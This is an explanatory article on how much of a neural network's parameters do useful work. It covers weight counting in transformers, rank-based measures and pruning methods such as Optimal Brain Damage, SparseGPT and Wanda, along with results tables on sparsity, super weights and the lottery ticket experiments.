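# Parameter efficiency and unused capacity in neural networks: what fraction of the weights do useful work

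## What does it mean for a weight to do useful work?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a long list of numbers, called parameters, that are learned in training rather than written by hand. A trained network often keeps working after someone sets a large share of its parameters to zero, and some networks lose the ability to learn new things as training goes on. Both facts suggest that a network uses less capacity than its parameter count implies. Researchers have tried to measure the difference, but their measurements disagree, largely because "used" can mean several different things.

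The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a parameter as a real number that is set during training and that the network uses in its computations. Parameters are either weights, which multiply the network's inputs, or biases, which the network adds afterwards. Biases are comparatively few, and people often call all parameters "weights". The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Jurafsky and Martin say that current model families range from under a billion to many trillions.

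### Neurons, layers and training

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a bias and puts the result through an activation function. A common activation function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero (Aalto University, *Basics of neural networks*). Take a ReLU neuron with weights 1 and −3 and no bias. On inputs 4 and 1 the sum is 1, so the neuron outputs 1. On inputs 2 and 1 the sum is −1, so it outputs 0, and it would still output 0 if either weight were slightly different. Whether small changes to these weights affect the output therefore depends on the input.

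A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs. Its weights form a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per input. Networks stack layers so that each receives the outputs of the one before, and the layers between the input and the final output are the hidden layers. Stacking is only worthwhile because of the activation function. Without it, two layers in a row would amount to multiplying by two matrices, which a single matrix could replace.

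Training uses a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are on some data. Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The basic procedure doesn't account for how many weights the network ends up needing.

Large language models go through several rounds of training. Pretraining adjusts the weights to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning does the same on a smaller collection of instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for its actions and shifts its weights to make better-rewarded actions more likely. Language models, for example, are now rewarded for correct answers to mathematics problems. Training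 for game-playing systems often also includes a value network, which estimates how much reward is still to come.

### Where a transformer keeps its weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In an earlier draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the transformer as a stack of blocks that process each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width. Each block contains an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Each layer computes a result from the vector and adds it to the vector through a residual connection, so a layer whose result is close to zero leaves the vector almost unchanged.

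Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. Three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores the current token's query against the keys of that token and the earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and takes an average of the values weighted by those shares. A fourth matrix maps the average back to width d. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own smaller matrices. The original transformer had a width of 512 and eight heads of size 64. The feed-forward layer then works on each token separately. It expands the vector, to 2,048 numbers in the original transformer, applies a ReLU and shrinks it back to 512.

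*Benchmarking down-scaled (not so large) pre-trained language models* (2021) counts the weights in a transformer block step by step. At width d, the query, key and value matrices of all heads together hold 3d² weights, and the output matrix holds d². The feed-forward layer has two matrices of size d by 4d, which hold 8d² weights. A block therefore has about 12d² weights, or 3.1 million at width 512, and two thirds of them are in the feed-forward layer.

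The fraction of a model that is removed when weights are deleted depends on whether the embedding table counts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) defined model size as 12d² times the number of blocks, where d is the model's width. They left out the embedding table, which holds one vector of length d for every token in the vocabulary, because their trends were cleaner without it. In small models, the table can hold a large share of the weights. One baseline model in *YuriiFormer* (2026) has 12 blocks of width 768, which gives 84.9 million weights by this rule. The token table adds 38.6 million, bringing the total to within 0.1 million of the 123.6 million that the paper reports. Removing half the weights in the blocks would remove 50% of the model by Kaplan and colleagues' definition, but 34% if the table counts.

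Newer designs shift these proportions. Many models use a feed-forward layer with three matrices instead of two, and How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts attention's share of such a block at about a quarter. Mixture-of-experts models make a bigger change. Each block has many feed-forward networks (the experts) and sends each token to only one or a few of them. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) counts 4d² attention weights per block plus 9d² per expert, with one expert active for each token. With eight experts, a block holds 76d² weights and each token passes through 13d² of them, about 17%. The other 83% may be used for the next token, so being unused for this one doesn't justify deleting them.

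### Rank and singular values

Several measures in this field count directions instead of weights, using two ideas from linear algebra. Multiplying every point on a circle of radius 1 by a 2-by-2 matrix generally turns the circle into an ellipse. The singular values of the matrix are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) stretches the circle by a factor of 3 in one direction and leaves the other unchanged, so its singular values are 3 and 1. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0) flattens the circle into a line segment, so its singular values are 3 and 0.

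The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, or equivalently the number of independent directions left after the multiplication. It is 2 for the first matrix and 1 for the second. A matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.01) also has rank 2, although its ellipse is so thin that for most purposes it is a line. Few singular values in real networks are exactly zero, so strict rank counts too many directions, and researchers count only the singular values that are large enough to matter. For example, the effective rank common in work on reinforcement learning is the smallest number of top singular values that add up to at least 99% of the sum of all of them.

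The matrix can also hold a network's outputs instead of its weights. The feature matrix contains the outputs of the last hidden layer for many inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron. If the third neuron always outputs the sum of the first two, those three columns span only two dimensions, no matter how active the third neuron is.

### Six questions in one

With this vocabulary, "is this weight used?" comes apart into at least six questions, each with its own procedure and its own unit.

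- Can it be removed? Researchers set chosen weights to zero, or delete whole neurons or layers, and check what performance remains. This is pruning. The usual figure is the sparsity, the share of weights that are zero; 90% sparsity leaves one weight in ten.
- Is its neuron ever active? A dead neuron outputs zero on every input tested. A dormant neuron has an average activation at or below some small fraction of its layer's average.
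- Does its layer change the output? Thanks to the residual connection, a transformer with one block missing still has a path from input to output, and one can compare the results with and without the block.
- How many directions do the features span? The answer is a rank, strict or effective, of the feature matrix.
- How many directions must training adjust? The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable directions that reaches a set share of full training's performance. A related figure, update sparsity, is the share of weights whose stored values are the same before and after fine-tuning.
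- How many bits does it store? Here one estimates how much information the model holds about its training data and divides by the number of parameters.

All of these are attempts to measure a network's effective capacity, which is how much it uses of what a network of its size could represent or store. A figure for effective capacity means little without naming the measure used, as very small examples can show.

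### Sixteen ones against four

A layer with four inputs, four outputs and no activation function has 16 weights. If all of them are 1, every output is the sum of the inputs, so the layer turns (1, 2, 3, 4), or any other four numbers that sum to 10, into (10, 10, 10, 10). If the weights instead form the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the layer returns (1, 2, 3, 4) unchanged.

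| | All ones | Identity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-zero weights | 16 | 4 |
| Singular values | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Rank | 1 | 4 |
| Free numbers in a 4-by-4 matrix of that rank | 7 | 16 |

By the count of non-zero weights, the matrix of ones is four times as full as the identity. By rank it is a quarter as full. The last row comes from a formula in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008): an n-by-n matrix of rank r has (2n − r)r degrees of freedom, meaning numbers that one can choose freely. *Algebraic Variety Models for High-Rank Matrix Completion* (2017) gives the reasoning behind an equivalent formula. For rank one, choose the first column, which takes four numbers. Each of the other three columns is a multiple of it and takes one number more. That makes seven. (The formula assumes a first column that is not all zeros.)

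Pruning does not remove this redundancy. Setting any single weight in the matrix of ones to zero removes one input from one output, which changes what the layer computes and raises its rank from 1 to 2. The layer can instead be rebuilt with eight weights by placing a single neuron in the middle, again without an activation function, that adds up the four inputs and passes the total to all four outputs. Only seven degrees of freedom among these eight weights affect the outputs, because doubling the four incoming weights and halving the four outgoing ones changes nothing.

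Real transformers contain the same kind of slack. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that an attention head's value and output matrices affect the result only through their product. In the original transformer, one head's two matrices hold 65,536 weights, but their product, which has rank 64, has only 61,440 free numbers by the formula above. The head's weights can therefore move in 4,096 directions without affecting the output. Yet zeroing any one of the 65,536 weights would in general change the output.

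### Two identical neurons

The second example comes from Srinivas and Babu (2015), *Data-free parameter pruning for Deep Neural Networks*. Two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, so they always produce the same output. Suppose each feeds the next layer through an output weight of 3, and both output 2 on some input. Together they contribute 12. Deleting one neuron cuts the contribution to 6, but doubling the other's output weight to 6 restores it to 12. This adjustment, which Srinivas and Babu call "surgery", preserves the pair's original contribution on every input.

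Either neuron can be removed if the remaining weights may change to compensate, but not if they must stay fixed. Both can't be removed together, because their contribution would then be zero and there would be nothing left to adjust. Counting the neurons that can be removed individually can therefore overstate how many can be removed together.

Summing the effects of individual deletions can also overstate their combined effect. If the two neurons have output weights of 3 and −3, their contributions cancel on every input. Deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one, without adjusting the remaining weights, changes the output. Whether weights are removable therefore depends on which others are removed with them and how the remaining weights may be adjusted. A percentage from a pruning experiment describes one set of weights that could be removed, so it doesn't classify each weight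 as useful or useless.

There is a complete theory of exact redundancy for networks with a single hidden layer and the S-shaped activation function tanh. Building on a 1992 proof by Sussmann, *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) lists the only ways such a network can be larger than it needs to be: a neuron has a zero outgoing weight; a neuron has zero incoming weight, so it contributes a constant that the output bias can absorb; or two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are identical or exactly opposite. A fast algorithm deletes and merges neurons until none of these conditions holds, leaving the smallest network that computes the same function.

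Exact redundancy of this kind is rare. Weights drawn at random would meet one of the conditions with probability zero, and although training does not draw weights at random, trained networks are usually only close to compressible. Farrugia-Roberts therefore also asks how small a network one could reach by changing each weight by at most a fixed amount, and proves that deciding whether a given size is reachable is NP-complete. No efficient method can settle every case unless P equals NP. A fast greedy procedure gives an upper bound on the smallest reachable size, and I expect most practical pruning methods also give only upper bounds. A pruned network that still works proves that the deleted part was dispensable, but a failure may only mean that the method deleted the wrong part.

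Saying that a network "still works" without some of its weights also requires specifying the inputs. *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) removes ReLU neurons that are off for every input in a chosen set, and merges some of those that are always on, since an always-on ReLU is a linear function. The outputs stay exactly the same, but only for inputs from that set. A neuron that responded only to Finnish text would look dead in a test on English.

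Bushnaq and colleagues define an effective parameter count, which in the simplest case is the number of parameters minus the number of directions in which they can move without changing the network's behaviour. In general, the count depends on a tolerance, which is how large a change in behaviour one is willing to ignore. Their toy case has a single weight w and the loss c²w² + w⁴, with c very small. At a coarse tolerance the w⁴ term dominates, the loss is very flat around zero, and the weight counts as half a parameter. At a fine tolerance the c²w² term dominates and the same weight counts as one. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem, but Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that someone comparing several training runs on one task could reasonably set it by the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed.

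## How many weights can be removed from a trained network?

Pruning needs a rule for choosing which weights to delete, because there are too many combinations to try them all. Even with only 100 weights, there are about 10²⁹ ways to delete half of them. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) derived a rule that some of the best results of 2026 still rely on.

### The cost of deleting one weight

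Le Cun and colleagues call the increase in loss from deleting a weight its saliency. Measuring it directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and testing the network again every time, so they estimate it from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If each weight wᵢ changes by a small amount δᵢ, the loss changes by approximately

Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. The slope gᵢ is how fast the loss changes with weight i. The curvature hᵢᵢ is how fast that slope itself changes, and hᵢⱼ is how much a change in weight j alters the slope for weight i.

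Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the slopes are close to zero, so the first sum drops out. Le Cun and colleagues also discard the last sum. Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ, which leaves

saliency of weight i = ½ hᵢᵢwᵢ²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.01 scores ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.00125, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 2 scores ½ × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01. The smaller weight matters eight times as much, but deleting the smallest weights first would remove it before the larger one.

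The diagonal approximation discards the last sum. This was necessary in practice because the full table of second derivatives had 6.5 million entries for a network of about 2,600 weights, but it ignores every interaction between weights. Suppose the loss is ½(w₁ + w₂)² and training has left the weights at 3 and −3, which gives a loss of zero. Each weight has a curvature of 1 and a saliency of 4.5, so the estimated increase in loss from deleting both is 9, while the real increase is zero. The approximation can also underestimate the increase. With a loss of ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and both weights at 1, the estimate for deleting both is 1 and the real increase is 2.

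Le Cun and colleagues tried the rule on a network that recognized handwritten zip code digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights in order of saliency did much less damage than deleting the smallest weights first. The estimated loss matched the real loss for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that the real loss rose faster than the estimate, partly because the estimate left out interactions between weights. When they retrained the surviving weights, they could delete about 1,500, or 60%, with almost no change in performance on the training or test data.

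*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) restores the interactions between weights. Its method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also uses them to adjust the weights that remain. For example, if two weights of 1 each have a curvature of 1 and the interaction between them is 0.9, deleting the first and leaving the second unchanged raises the error by 0.5. Increasing the second to 1.9 compensates for most of the loss of the first, and the error rises by only 0.095. This adjustment generalizes the one Srinivas and Babu made for identical neurons.

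Interest in pruning revived with the larger networks of the 2010s. In 2013 Denil and colleagues showed that a small share of a network's weights could be enough to predict most of the others. This is the same kind of redundancy as in the matrix of ones, and it doesn't mean that the predictable weights can be set to zero. In 2015 Han and colleagues removed most of the weights of two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, by deleting the smallest weights from the trained networks and retraining the rest. Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) describes 90% sparsity as easy to reach on ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with the best methods of the time, which involve a lot of retraining. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2023) reports that an earlier study without retraining removed about 45% of ResNet50's weights before accuracy noticeably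 fell.

### Pruning a language model in one pass

Retraining a model with more than 100 billion weights was too expensive for most researchers, so work on language models turned to one-shot pruning, which uses a small sample of text to choose the weights and involves no further training. SparseGPT, the method of Frantar and Alistarh, was the first to do this accurately at that scale. It deals with one weight matrix at a time:

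1. Run 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the model and record the inputs that reach the matrix.
2. Look for a sparse matrix whose outputs on those inputs are as close as possible to the original outputs, in squared error. This error is exactly quadratic in the weights, so the formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon hold without approximation.
3. Take the first 128 columns and work out, for each weight, what its deletion would cost if other weights compensated. Mark the cheapest ones for deletion, up to the target share.
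4. Go through these columns from left to right. After each deletion, adjust the weights further to the right in the same row to compensate. Then take the next 128 columns.

Adjusting only the weights to the right loses some accuracy but greatly reduces computation. The interactions between weights depend only on the inputs, which are the same for every row of the matrix. If the columns are processed in the same order for every row, all rows can share one series of matrix inversions, whereas a full adjustment would need a separate inversion for each row. With this shortcut, Frantar and Alistarh pruned a model of 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single GPU.

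Wanda, the method of *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), is simpler. It scores each weight by its absolute size times the size of the input it multiplies, measured over a sample of text, then deletes the lowest scorers without changing the other weights. A weight of 0.5 on an input of size 0.1 therefore scores lower (0.05) than a weight of 0.1 on an input of size 2 (0.2). Deleting a weight w changes the layer's output by wx when the input is x, so the total squared error is w² times the sum of x² over the sample, and Wanda's score is the square root of that error. In effect, Wanda applies the diagonal approximation from Optimal Brain Damage to the output of one layer instead of the loss of the whole network.

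The usual test of a pruned language model is perplexity, the exponential of its average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Frantar and Alistarh measured it on Wikipedia text for the OPT family of models:

| OPT model | Unpruned | 50%, smallest weights deleted | 50%, SparseGPT | 2:4 pattern, SparseGPT |
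| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 265 | 13.48 | 17.18 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 12,000 | 11.17 | 12.96 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 4,200 | 9.32 | 10.09 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 43,000 | 8.21 | 8.74 |

Deleting the smallest weights ruins all of these models. A few of the inputs inside large language models are far larger than the rest, so a small weight on a very large input can matter a great deal. Removing half the weights with SparseGPT does less damage to larger models. It raises perplexity by about nine points in the model with 125 million weights and not at all in the one with 66 billion. SparseGPT can remove 60% of the weights from the 175-billion-weight model with little loss.

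Frantar and Alistarh suspect that the largest models have more weights than they need. The amount of training text may be part of the explanation. By Jin and colleagues' figures, the OPT models were trained on 180 billion tokens, about one per weight for the largest of them, while LLaMA-13B was trained on 77 per weight. A model that has learned little for its size probably has more weights it can lose, so the OPT results may overstate how many can be removed from models trained on more text.

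### Going past 60%

Beyond 60%, the results depend mainly on whether the surviving weights can train again. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023 with an unpruned perplexity of 5.47, to much higher sparsities:

| Method | 70% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanda, no retraining | 69.91 | 9,313 | 14,000 | 640,000 |
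| SparseGPT, no retraining | 26.02 | 1,514 | 5,619 | no valid result |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
| Gradual pruning during retraining | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

The last row is Jang and colleagues' own method, which returns to the saliency measure from Optimal Brain Damage. Computing the curvature for billions of weights would take a lot of computation, so they replace it with a running average of squared gradients, which the training software already keeps. They rank all the weights in the model together, raise the sparsity in 50 steps during the first half of retraining, and then train the remaining weights without changing which ones are deleted. Retraining uses 524 million tokens of text and takes about ten hours on four GPUs at this model size.

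Pruning gradually matters little at moderate sparsity but a lot at high sparsity. When Jang and colleagues used the same saliency but deleted all the weights in one step before retraining, perplexity was only 0.01 higher at 70% sparsity, but at 90% it was 14.11 instead of 11.60. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, found the same pattern with a method that retrains only a small part of the model. On LLaMA-2-7B, a single step was slightly better at 50% sparsity (6.54 against 6.66) and far worse at 90% (34.17 against 20.98). Pruning in four stages achieved most of the gain. The derivation of saliency suggests roughly this pattern, because the estimate is only good for small changes from a minimum of the loss, and retraining between steps brings the network back towards one.

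Jang and colleagues pruned a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Removing 70% of its weights raised its perplexity from 5.12 to 6.71, and removing 90% raised it to 10.08. Randrianantenaina and colleagues pruned models as large as LLaMA-2-70B, whose perplexity rose from 3.32 to 11.69 at 90% sparsity. They retrained on only 67 million tokens, so retraining on more would probably lower the perplexity.

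The share of weights that can be removed without retraining has grown much less. The best one-shot method in Randrianantenaina and colleagues' comparison on LLaMA-2-7B reached a perplexity of 18.88 at 70% sparsity and 232 at 90%. But a terrible result straight after pruning is a poor guide to what retraining can recover. In *Small LLMs* (2026), one model had a perplexity of about 36,800 after half its weights were removed as whole channels, and retraining on 50 billion tokens brought it level with models pruned by other methods.

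Perplexity also makes the very sparse models look better than they are. Jang and colleagues averaged the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B over seven multiple-choice tests. The unpruned model scored 59.7%, and versions ruined by one-shot pruning still scored 32 to 35%, since some guesses are right. Gradual pruning gave 52.1% at 70% sparsity, 42.3% at 90% and 37.8% at 99%. At 90% sparsity, the gradually pruned model had lost nearly two thirds of the unpruned model's lead over the ruined ones.

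### Patterns that hardware can use

These sparsities are for networks in which the zeros can be anywhere. Ordinary GPUs gain little from scattered zeros, so hardware makers support more regular patterns. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four consecutive weights in a row are zero, and Nvidia's recent GPUs can skip them.

Removing two weights from every group of four, a 2:4 pattern, eliminates half the weights but leaves less choice about which half than free-form pruning does. For eight consecutive weights, there are 70 ways to remove any four, but only 36 ways to remove two from each group of four. If all four weights in a group are important, pruning must still remove two of them. In Frantar and Alistarh's results, the 2:4 pattern raises OPT-2.7B's perplexity by nearly four points more than free-form pruning at the same sparsity, and OPT-175B's by about half a point more. A looser 4:8 pattern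 gives perplexities between the two.

*OPTIMA* (2025) reports that smaller models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, fell to almost random accuracy under every method tested when the 2:4 pattern was applied to their attention layers. Its main experiments therefore applied the pattern only to the feed-forward layers, which is also common in practice. Those layers hold two thirds of a standard block's weights, so the "50%" of the 2:4 pattern removes only a third of the block's weights.

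Regularity limits pruning even more when whole columns of a matrix must be removed. Frantar and Alistarh note that it is difficult to remove more than 50% of ResNet50's weights by deleting columns without losing accuracy, even with extensive retraining, although removing 90% is easy when any individual weights can be deleted. So a network in which 90% of individual weights are expendable doesn't necessarily have many expendable neurons.

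When the zeros can fall anywhere, the software must store the positions of the surviving weights. Jang and colleagues' 95% sparse version of LLaMA-2-7B, run with special code for sparse matrices, took up 2.19 GB instead of 13.6 GB and produced text 3.2 times as fast. Memory shrank only about sixfold, although just a twentieth of the weights remained. If the positions follow no pattern, recording them takes at least 5.7 bits per surviving weight at this sparsity. Training determines these positions, so counting only the surviving weights understates how much information a sparse network contains.

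### What pruned models lose first

Jin and colleagues tested whether pruning harms all abilities equally. They pruned OPT and LLaMA models of 13 to 33 billion weights with SparseGPT, without retraining, and gave them questions that relied to different degrees on remembered facts. The table shows the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5%, in relative terms, of the unpruned models:

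| Task | Highest sparsity |
| --- | --- |
| Recall a fact (TriviaQA) | 30% |
| Recall a fact (WebQuestions) | 40% |
| Find the answer in a supplied passage (TriviaQA) | 50% |
| Find the answer in a supplied passage (NaturalQuestions) | 60% |
| Follow a passage that contradicts a known fact | 70% |

The models could also still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt at 60% sparsity. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared small models trained from scratch with large ones, so having fewer weights seems to harm recall of facts first, whether the model was pruned or was small from the start.

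The way pruning methods choose weights may make this worse, because saliency is averaged over data. A weight whose removal raises the loss by 1 on one input in 10,000 scores the same as a weight whose removal raises it by 0.0001 on every input. One-shot methods usually calculate saliency from only 128 passages, about 260,000 tokens, which will not include most of the facts stored in a model. Rare cases are vulnerable for the same reason. Jin and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues from 2019 and 2020, which found that pruning image classifiers could harm performance on categories with few examples without this showing in overall accuracy.

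Pruning also lowers accuracy on harder tasks. Jang and colleagues used their gradual method to prune Qwen3-8B-Base to 70% sparsity. Perplexity rose only from 6.93 to 9.00, and average multiple-choice accuracy fell from 65.1% to 57.8%. But accuracy fell from 87.6% to 28.1% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model must work through in writing, and from 25.9% to 14.4% on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. At 90% sparsity, accuracy was 2.4% on GSM8K and 5.6% on NQ-Open.

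In one problem, a worker earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for each hour after that, and the model must calculate the pay for 45 hours. The unpruned model adds $400 and five times $12 to get $460. With 70% of its weights removed, the model still calculates the overtime rate of $12 but adds it only once and answers $412. With 95% removed, it repeats parts of the question. Jang and colleagues retrained on general text without any mathematics practice, and they expect that further training could recover some of the loss.

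Pruning may do some damage at much lower sparsity. In *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models* (2026), Wanda reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 81.1% to 68.7% at 10% sparsity and 43.9% at 20%. These figures are noisy, because each test had only 128 questions, which gives a standard error of about four points. The same model did better on GSM8K at 20% sparsity than at 10%, and a Mistral model of similar size kept its GSM8K accuracy at both levels. Still, noise can't explain a fall of 37 points, and a fall that large would not have been expected from the rise in perplexity from 6.23 to 8.70.

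The effect of pruning is more complicated for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), pruning lowered one such model's accuracy by 1.9 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on the harder MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME, a mathematics competition. It also doubled the length of the model's working on GSM8K. *OBC-Prune* (2026) measured the sparsity at which reasoning models collapse, meaning that their accuracy falls below 5%. When standard text samples were used to choose which weights to remove, a model with 1.5 billion weights collapsed between 60% and 70% sparsity, and one with 7 billion collapsed between 70% and 80%. With better-chosen samples, the 7-billion model had about 46% accuracy at 70% sparsity but still collapsed at 80%.

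Part of this loss comes from pruned models failing to finish their answers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested pruned versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 problems that the unpruned model had solved. As sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, the share of correct answers fell from 91.7% to 77.8%. Wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, while attempts that reached the length limit without giving a final answer rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. Across all the MATH-500 problems used in the study, about 41% of these unfinished attempts at 60% sparsity already contained the correct answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, after which the model kept checking and repeating itself. Quadrupling the length limit rarely helped.

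Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the pruned model would still stop at a suitable point by giving it the unpruned model's working up to where that model had stopped. The pruned model assigned a probability above 0.9 to stopping there at 60% sparsity, but about 0.04 at 70%. They also made the pruned models finish more often and score higher by adding a fixed vector to their internal activations, without changing any weights. A fall in test scores at 50% or 60% sparsity can therefore overstate how much mathematical ability pruning has removed.

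### One weight in seven billion

However, deleting a single weight can leave a language model unable to produce meaningful text. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call these "super weights" and report that deleting one can multiply perplexity by about a thousand and reduce accuracy to guessing. They found that Llama-7B has one super weight, and that removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does far less harm.

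Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment. Zeroing the weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published raised perplexity by orders of magnitude in all five models where they tried this. In OLMo-7B, an open research model, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on an easy multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, so multiple-choice scores again failed to reflect most of the damage. Subramanian and colleagues then deleted the largest weights in five other models, with no measurable effect. Either these models have no super weights or size is a poor way to find them.

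Super weights are in the second matrix of a feed-forward layer and produce extremely large activations. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that caused the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples, so the effect doesn't depend on an unusual input.

Weights differ so much in importance that an average reveals almost nothing about individual ones. Half the weights of a large model may be expendable, but deleting a random half would remove a given super weight half the time. Even a super weight is not strictly essential, however. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting the super weight of OLMo-1B and training a small patch to one row of a matrix. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without recreating the original weight.

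### What a pruning percentage establishes

A pruning result gives only an upper bound on the number of weights a network needs, and a better method can lower that bound a great deal. At 90% sparsity, LLaMA-2-7B has a perplexity of 1,514 with SparseGPT and 11.60 with gradual pruning and retraining.

The bound also holds only for the tests that researchers ran. Qwen3-8B-Base can reach a perplexity of 9.00 with 30% of its weights, but it loses most of its ability to do school mathematics.

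When a network is retrained after pruning, the surviving weights take on new values. The fraction removed then shows how small a network one can reach from a large one, but the deleted weights may have been doing a great deal before the others took over. The pruned model can be compared with an ordinary one that has as many weights. Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B by 90.5%, to about the size of OPT-125M, and reached a perplexity of 25.23 against the small model's 27.60. Qwen2.5-1.5B, cut by 67%, reached 12.03 against 12.87 for Qwen2.5-0.5B. Starting large helped slightly in both cases, but with less retraining the advantage can disappear. The 90% sparse LLaMA-2-70B of Randrianantenaina and colleagues keeps about 7 billion weights and has a perplexity of 11.69, while the ordinary LLaMA-2-7B has 5.47.

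## Why train weights that can later be removed?

If a network works with a tenth of its weights, training only that tenth from the start would save a great deal of computation. Usually, though, it produces a worse network. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, compared several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

| Network | Test accuracy |
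| --- | --- |
| Full ResNet-50 | 76.8% |
| Pruned to 90% sparsity | 73.9% |
| Smaller network without zeros, same number of weights | 68.9% |
| 90% of connections deleted at random before training | 65.8% |

The last three networks have about the same number of weights, yet their accuracies differ by up to eight points. The review *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) reports that fixing a sparse pattern before training generally lowers accuracy, although networks pruned at random sometimes train well.

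### The lottery ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large untrained network contains a small part that could have learned the task alone. They call this part a winning ticket. It is a subnetwork that starts from its original random values and, trained by itself, matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. To find one, they train the full network first and work backwards, a procedure known as iterative magnitude pruning:

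1. Give every weight a random starting value and save a copy of these values.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest of the remaining weights, typically 20% of them.
4. Set the other weights back to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until few enough weights remain, then train these one last time.

Step 4 is the new part. Ordinary pruning keeps the trained values, so the remaining weights retain some of what the full network learned. Here, only the choice of which weights to keep carries over from training.

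The first test used LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits. Moderate pruning improved it. With 21% of the weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss (the loss on data held back from training) 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher. Accuracy fell back to the full network's level only when 3.6% of the weights, or roughly 9,600, were left. Pruning that far takes about 15 rounds of training, so the procedure is useful for studying training but doesn't reduce the computation it requires.

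Frankle and Carbin also kept the winning tickets' connections but gave them new random starting values. These networks learned more slowly the more connections they had lost. Their accuracy fell below the full network's when 21% of the weights remained, while the winning tickets' accuracy didn't fall below it until 2.9% remained. So the connections alone don't explain the tickets' success. The weights in winning tickets also moved further during training than the other weights did, so their starting values weren't simply close to the final ones.

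Three small convolutional networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 images stayed above their original accuracy with just over 2% of their weights. Winning tickets were harder to find in deeper networks. In VGG-19, which has 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin found none at the usual learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each training step. They found some after raising the learning rate gradually from zero at the start of training, and the smallest had 1.5% of the weights. A small residual network needed both this gradual increase and a lower learning rate, and its smallest winning ticket had 11.8% of the weights.

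### Why larger networks need rewinding

The original experiment fails on ImageNet. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. Accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 76.1% for the full network. It was almost as high when the remaining weights were given new random values (73.4%) or when the connections were chosen at random (73.1%).

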